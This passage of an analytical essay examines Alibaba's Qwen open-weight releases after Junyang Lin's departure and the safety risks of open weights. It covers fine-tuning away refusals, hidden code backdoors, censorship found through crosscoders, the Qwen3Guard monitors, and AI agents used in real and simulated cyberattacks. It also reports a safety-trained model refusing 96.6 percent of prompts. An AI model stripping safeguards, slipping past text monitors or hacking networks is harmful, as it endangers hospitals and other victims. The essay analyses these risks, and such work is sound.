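In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, Willison (2026) thought the trigger might have been the appointment of a researcher from Google's Gemini team to run Qwen, but said he had not confirmed this. LatePost described the new arrival, Zhou Hao, more narrowly as head of the later stages of training, while 36Kr reported that his exact position was still under discussion. Recode China AI also pointed to commercial pressure and competition for chips. Jia wondered whether friction between open source and business played a part, but called this "pure speculation".

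These accounts can all be partly true, but none of them shows that Lin left because Alibaba wanted to release fewer models. The dispute over the team's structure could also have happened at a company with only closed models.

### Alibaba's releases after he left

Recode China AI expected Alibaba to put less into open source after Lin left, though not to stop immediately. Five months later, on 3 August 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max. It released the weights later that month, which it had never done for a Max model, even under Lin.

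Few organisations can run the released model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, or about 4,800 gigabytes at two bytes each. The downloadable version reads only text and always reasons before answering, while Qwen's paid service offers image input, faster replies without reasoning and built-in tools. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) relayed reports that the custom licence requires companies that sell access to models or offer AI work assistants to negotiate separately once their revenue passes $50 million in 12 months. Companies using the model internally are exempt. Alibaba was thus trying to publish its best model while stopping large competitors from selling it freely.

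Alibaba released the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. eWeek saw the release as a way to draw in developers who would eventually have to pay for the Max model. Some may pay for it, but a company that needs a more capable model than the 27B can also switch to one from another provider.

Competition probably influenced the Max release more than any one person's convictions did. SuperDataScience's *SDS 1018* (2026) noted that Alibaba previewed the model two days after Moonshot, a Chinese company Alibaba partly funds, launched Kimi K3 with a similar promise of open weights. Lin may still have had some influence, because Qwen built the new model on the design of Qwen3.5, which his team had released before he left.

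Alibaba launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, without open weights on 16 November 2026, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), carried by Deccan Chronicle. It promised smaller open versions soon. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) contrasted this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only previous Max model that Alibaba had released with open weights. A Korean developers' forum's summary of the launch, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), found no mention of plans for the Max weights in Alibaba's announcement.

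Closing the model did not let Alibaba charge more. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max. Withholding the weights stops other hosts from selling Qwen4-Max, but they can still sell Kimi K3.1, which beat Qwen4-Max by 67.2 to 48.5 on a newer version of Terminal Bench. Zhou described this danger in 2025, saying that open models would catch up with a closed one anyway.

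The smaller versions followed quickly. On 4 December, TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported that Alibaba had released under Apache 2.0 a model with 35 billion parameters, about three billion of them active at a time. Alibaba had returned to its practice in Lin's time of making smaller models free and keeping the largest one closed.

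Alibaba evidently did not need Lin to keep releasing open-weight models, although it might have released more of them, or on less restrictive terms, if he had stayed. What he does with the weights at Pragmatik Labs will be a better test of his convictions, because there he will have to find the money for the next model himself.

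## The risks of open release and what Lin has said about them

The benefits Lin described go mostly to people who choose to download Qwen, but some of the risks fall on those who didn't, such as a hospital whose network someone hacks with the help of a free model.

### What Alibaba gives up by publishing weights

A company that offers a model only through an API can see how people use it. It won't catch every misuse, but it can close the account of someone who seems to be planning a crime, and it can fix a flaw in its safeguards for every customer at once. Once Alibaba has published a model's weights, it can do none of this for the copies other people run, and it doesn't know who has them. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, Alibaba can try to remove it from the next version, but people can still use the old one.

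Safeguards trained into a model offer limited protection once its weights are public. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training only adjusts the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Removing the refusals takes far less data and computing power than building the model did. Criminals can remove them by fine-tuning the model, which developers also need to do for legitimate changes such as improving Qwen's Urdu.

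Alibaba accepts much of this argument. In *Why Open Weight?*, an undated page on its website, the company says it offers its most capable models only through its own tools and API, to balance safety against the benefits of public access. It says an API lets it monitor use, enforce rules and respond quickly to new threats. This explanation is convenient, because the models Alibaba considers too capable to publish are also the ones it most wants to sell. Alibaba also departed from this policy in August 2026, when it published Qwen3.8-Max. Still, the reasoning is sound, and it also applies to smaller models, though they can do less harm.

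The risk of releasing a model's weights depends on what the model can do. The 1.8B model that Lin's colleague wanted to give to students, for example, would be of little use to a criminal. Someone who can't download Qwen will download another company's model, and a defender of open release could point this out. But every developer of open-weight models can say the same about the others, and each stronger release makes a more capable model free to everyone.

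### Hidden behaviour and censorship

Some buyers have a different worry: Qwen comes from China, and they can't see what it was trained on. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open model OLMo, wrote in Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* in May 2025 that people vastly underestimated how many companies could not use Qwen or DeepSeek for this reason. Some of these companies would have run the models on their own machines and understood that the weights could not send anything back to China, but they worried about the output. For example, a model might write code with a backdoor, a deliberate security hole, so rarely that ordinary tests would miss it.

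Lambert knew of no evidence that the Chinese state had tampered with the models, and he thought they were very probably safe. But he argued that Chinese developers could not fully convince Western companies of this without releasing the training data. He admitted that his evidence of companies' reluctance was hearsay and that he had an interest in OLMo's success. By contrast, in a survey from the first half of 2025, 87 percent of 292 European AI users said they would be willing to use Chinese models, though a company's lawyers could overrule developers who are willing.

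Publishing the data would help less than it might seem, because Qwen3's training data is far too large for anyone to read, and a few thousand examples were enough to make models misbehave in Betley and colleagues' experiment. A buyer would also have to trust that the published data was complete. Most closed American models have the same problem, and their customers can't examine the weights either. The objection is therefore more a reason to distrust Alibaba than to oppose open weights.

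The evidence of censorship is much stronger. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), researchers asked Qwen3-8B about the significance of 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and it replied that it could not provide information on the topic. They also compared what happens inside different models and found patterns that only Qwen had, some of which matched Chinese Communist Party narratives. When they strengthened these patterns and asked "What's on your mind?", the model produced text in line with those narratives. Without the change, its answer was neutral.

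The refusals also go beyond a few famous topics. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Chinese-developed models refused requests for help organising people much more often than requests to express a political opinion, even when the planned activity was lawful, peaceful and supportive of the government. The models also refused 42 percent of anti-government requests that had little to do with organising anyone. They don't seem to have simply mistaken this criticism for mobilisation, because the three models that agreed to classify such criticism correctly recognised 95.2 percent of it as not mobilising people.

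Lin's argument for derivative models assumes that users can change what they don't like. Colville, Yang and colleagues cast doubt on this in *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report. They tested models from ten companies, some of which had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's practice of shaping opinion through both what it tells people and what it withholds. Developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove it. Some Qwen models gave guided answers in English that they did not give in other languages. The study is qualitative, so it can't show how often a typical user would meet such an answer. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence operations, funded the study.

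How much this matters depends on the use. Lambert notes that Chinese models are often less restrictive than American ones on subjects unrelated to China, and a company sorting invoices has no reason to care how Qwen answers questions about Taiwan. Willison (2025) noted that Qwen does express views on Taiwan, and a school or a newspaper should care about that. So should some of the people Lin most wanted to help, who have no other good model in their language to compare Qwen's answers with. They may not know they are using Qwen, since a company that offers a chatbot built on it doesn't have to tell them.

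### Qwen3Guard

In September 2025 the team released Qwen3Guard, and Lin wrote that people "just don't have any idea about the safety work" it had done. This seems to be the closest he came to answering critics of Qwen's safety.

Qwen3Guard is a separate model that labels prompts and answers so that an application can block unsafe ones. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions, each in three sizes from 0.6B to 8B parameters, all free under Apache 2.0. Both versions label text as safe, unsafe or controversial, meaning that some applications would allow it and others would not. Developers can use the strict setting to treat controversial text as unsafe or the loose setting to allow it.

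One version, Qwen3Guard-Gen, classifies whole texts. Given a set of safety rules and a prompt or finished answer, it generates a verdict and the kind of harm. For answers, it also indicates whether the answer is a refusal. The team trained it on more than 1.19 million examples. To find the controversial ones, the team trained a stricter and a more lenient model on half of the data, used both to label the other half, and marked the examples where the labels differed.

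The team measured performance with F1 scores, which run up to 100 and are high only if a guard catches most unsafe texts without raising many false alarms. The 8B model averaged 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, compared with 87.0 for the best earlier guard model, and 83.9 on seven sets of English answers, compared with 79.9. For each test, the team counted whichever of the model's settings scored better. This is defensible, because a business can also pick the setting that suits its rules, but it favors Qwen. With the strict setting throughout, the averages are 86.2 and 83.6, so the model loses its lead on prompts but still leads on answers.

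The other version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, checks an answer as the model writes it. Chatbots usually show their answers word by word, so a guard that checks only the finished answer may act too late. Qwen3Guard-Stream rates every token and flags the answer when two in a row look unsafe or controversial, so the application can cut it off. To train it, the team had to find where each bad answer went wrong. They had several models continue the answer from every point and picked the first point where at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. They kept that point only if another model also classified the text up to there as unsafe.

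The Stream version scored about two points lower on average than the Gen version. On 813 hand-labelled answers, it first flagged unsafe content in the right sentence about 86 percent of the time. It did worse on 569 samples that included a model's reasoning, detecting the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8 percent of them.

Qwen3Guard also bears on the censorship worry. One of its nine categories is "Politically Sensitive Topics", which the team defines as deliberately false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. On the team's Chinese test of such prompts, the 8B model scored 88.6 in the strict setting, while no earlier guard scored above 48.3. A big lead is unsurprising because the team designed the test. A buyer would also want to know which claims about history the guard treats as false.

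This was substantial work, and Lin may have been right that people had overlooked it. The guard is most useful to a business that wants its own chatbot to behave safely. It doesn't stop someone who downloads Qwen to misuse it, because that person can run Qwen without the guard. Alibaba can enforce the use of a guard only on its own API.

The team also used the guard to train a model, which is a better answer to this problem. It rewarded Qwen3-4B for answers that the guard classified as safe, then tested it on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. Before this training, an outside guard model rated 64.7 percent of its answers in non-thinking mode as safe. Rewarding safety alone raised the figure to 100 percent, but the model then refused 96.6 percent of the time. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, 98.1 percent of the answers were rated safe and the model refused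 5.3 percent of the time. A larger Qwen model rated fewer of the answers as safe, with the share rising from 47.5 to 86.5 percent.

Anyone who downloads the retrained model gets these safeguards, but can still remove them with further training. The starting figures reflect less well on Alibaba, because they describe a model it had released months earlier. Colville and colleagues also said that people could obtain dangerous information from DeepSeek's models and older Qwen models.

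### What Lin said about agents

Lin raised a different safety problem at AGI-Next in January 2026, when the moderator asked him what the next big shift in AI would be. He described models that learn by themselves and decide what to do without waiting for a person to ask, because something in their surroundings prompts them. He said this created a "behavioral safety" risk, in Geopolitechs's translation, that was even bigger than content safety. He was more worried about models doing the wrong thing than saying it, and gave the extreme example of a model throwing a bomb into the conference venue. He compared developing such a system to raising a child, who needs the right values as well as abilities. He still considered self-directed agents a critical next step.

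Such agents could be open or closed, and Lin did not mention open release, so he was neither defending the publication of weights nor admitting that it is dangerous. His remark still raises a problem for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can continue its training, and may change the values Alibaba gave it while keeping its abilities. A guard like Qwen3Guard would also be less help with agents, because it checks text, and an agent can do damage through a series of commands that each look harmless.

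In his posts, podcasts and talks, Lin does not seem to have replied directly to the objections about misuse, state censorship or backdoors. This does not tell us his position, because interviewers may not have asked, and he worked for a Chinese company, where it may have been hard to speak freely, especially about censorship.

### The safety case for openness

Alibaba argues that open release makes AI safer because public access lets researchers, companies and civil society examine its models and find weaknesses early. It also says that organisations can fine-tune a model on sensitive data without sending that data to anyone, and that advanced AI should not belong to a few large companies. Lin's support for open weights doesn't show that he agreed with all of these arguments.

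Good evidence supports the argument about scrutiny. Outsiders could look for party narratives inside Qwen3-8B only because they had the weights. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, the strongest earlier guard model on English prompts, was derived from Qwen, so open release had already let other people build a safety tool. Scrutiny can also be quick. Willison (2024), in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, recounted that Leonard Lin (a different Lin) spent the weekend after Qwen2's release testing it for censorship, although asking it questions would have required only an API. But when outsiders find a fault in an open-weight model, nobody can make people who have already downloaded it install the fix.

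Private use is valuable to a hospital with patient records, but the same privacy protects someone planning an attack. The point about concentrated power is harder to test. If only a few companies have capable models, they and their governments can decide who may use them and for what, and open weights make that control more difficult. But Alibaba is also a large company under a government's influence, and if millions of people build on Qwen, its developers' choices about Tiananmen or Taiwan will reach all of them.

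### Evidence from 2026

In July 2026, when Moonshot was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined the model's hacking abilities. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest frontier models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while American frontier models reached 28.5, according to Forkast. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

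That gap was some comfort because it gave defenders time to prepare before an equally capable model became free to download. But open models improved quickly. In October Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, and this time it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not exceed the cyberattack capabilities already freely available. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for the released version and 33.3 percent for K3.

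Removing the material before release makes sense for open weights, because users would have to teach the model what it lacks rather than just switch off a safeguard. But this lowered the score of Moonshot's model by only about a tenth, and the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill, which is what most users want. One company's restraint also doesn't achieve much if its competitors don't follow. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so an attacker who found K3.1 Pro too limited already had an alternative.

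By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise to attackers combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The use of open models in these attacks supports the critics of open release. But attackers can also reach closed models through resellers, although a company that discovers a reseller can shut off its access.

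The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited only known weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the tools worked faster and more thoroughly than people without them, at little cost, but were conspicuous enough for defenders to notice. The agency said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. So far, open models seem to have made familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent, which is still a serious problem for organisations that have neglected their security.

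Neither article names Qwen as a model that attackers used. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, gave DeepSeek as the example and said that attackers were using older models with safeguards "easy to overcome". In one case, an attacker gave an AI agent very basic instructions to get into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, and within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw. Loui's account weakens the case for Alibaba's usual compromise of withholding only its largest models, because a model with good hacking software around it doesn't have to be the newest or the best to do harm.
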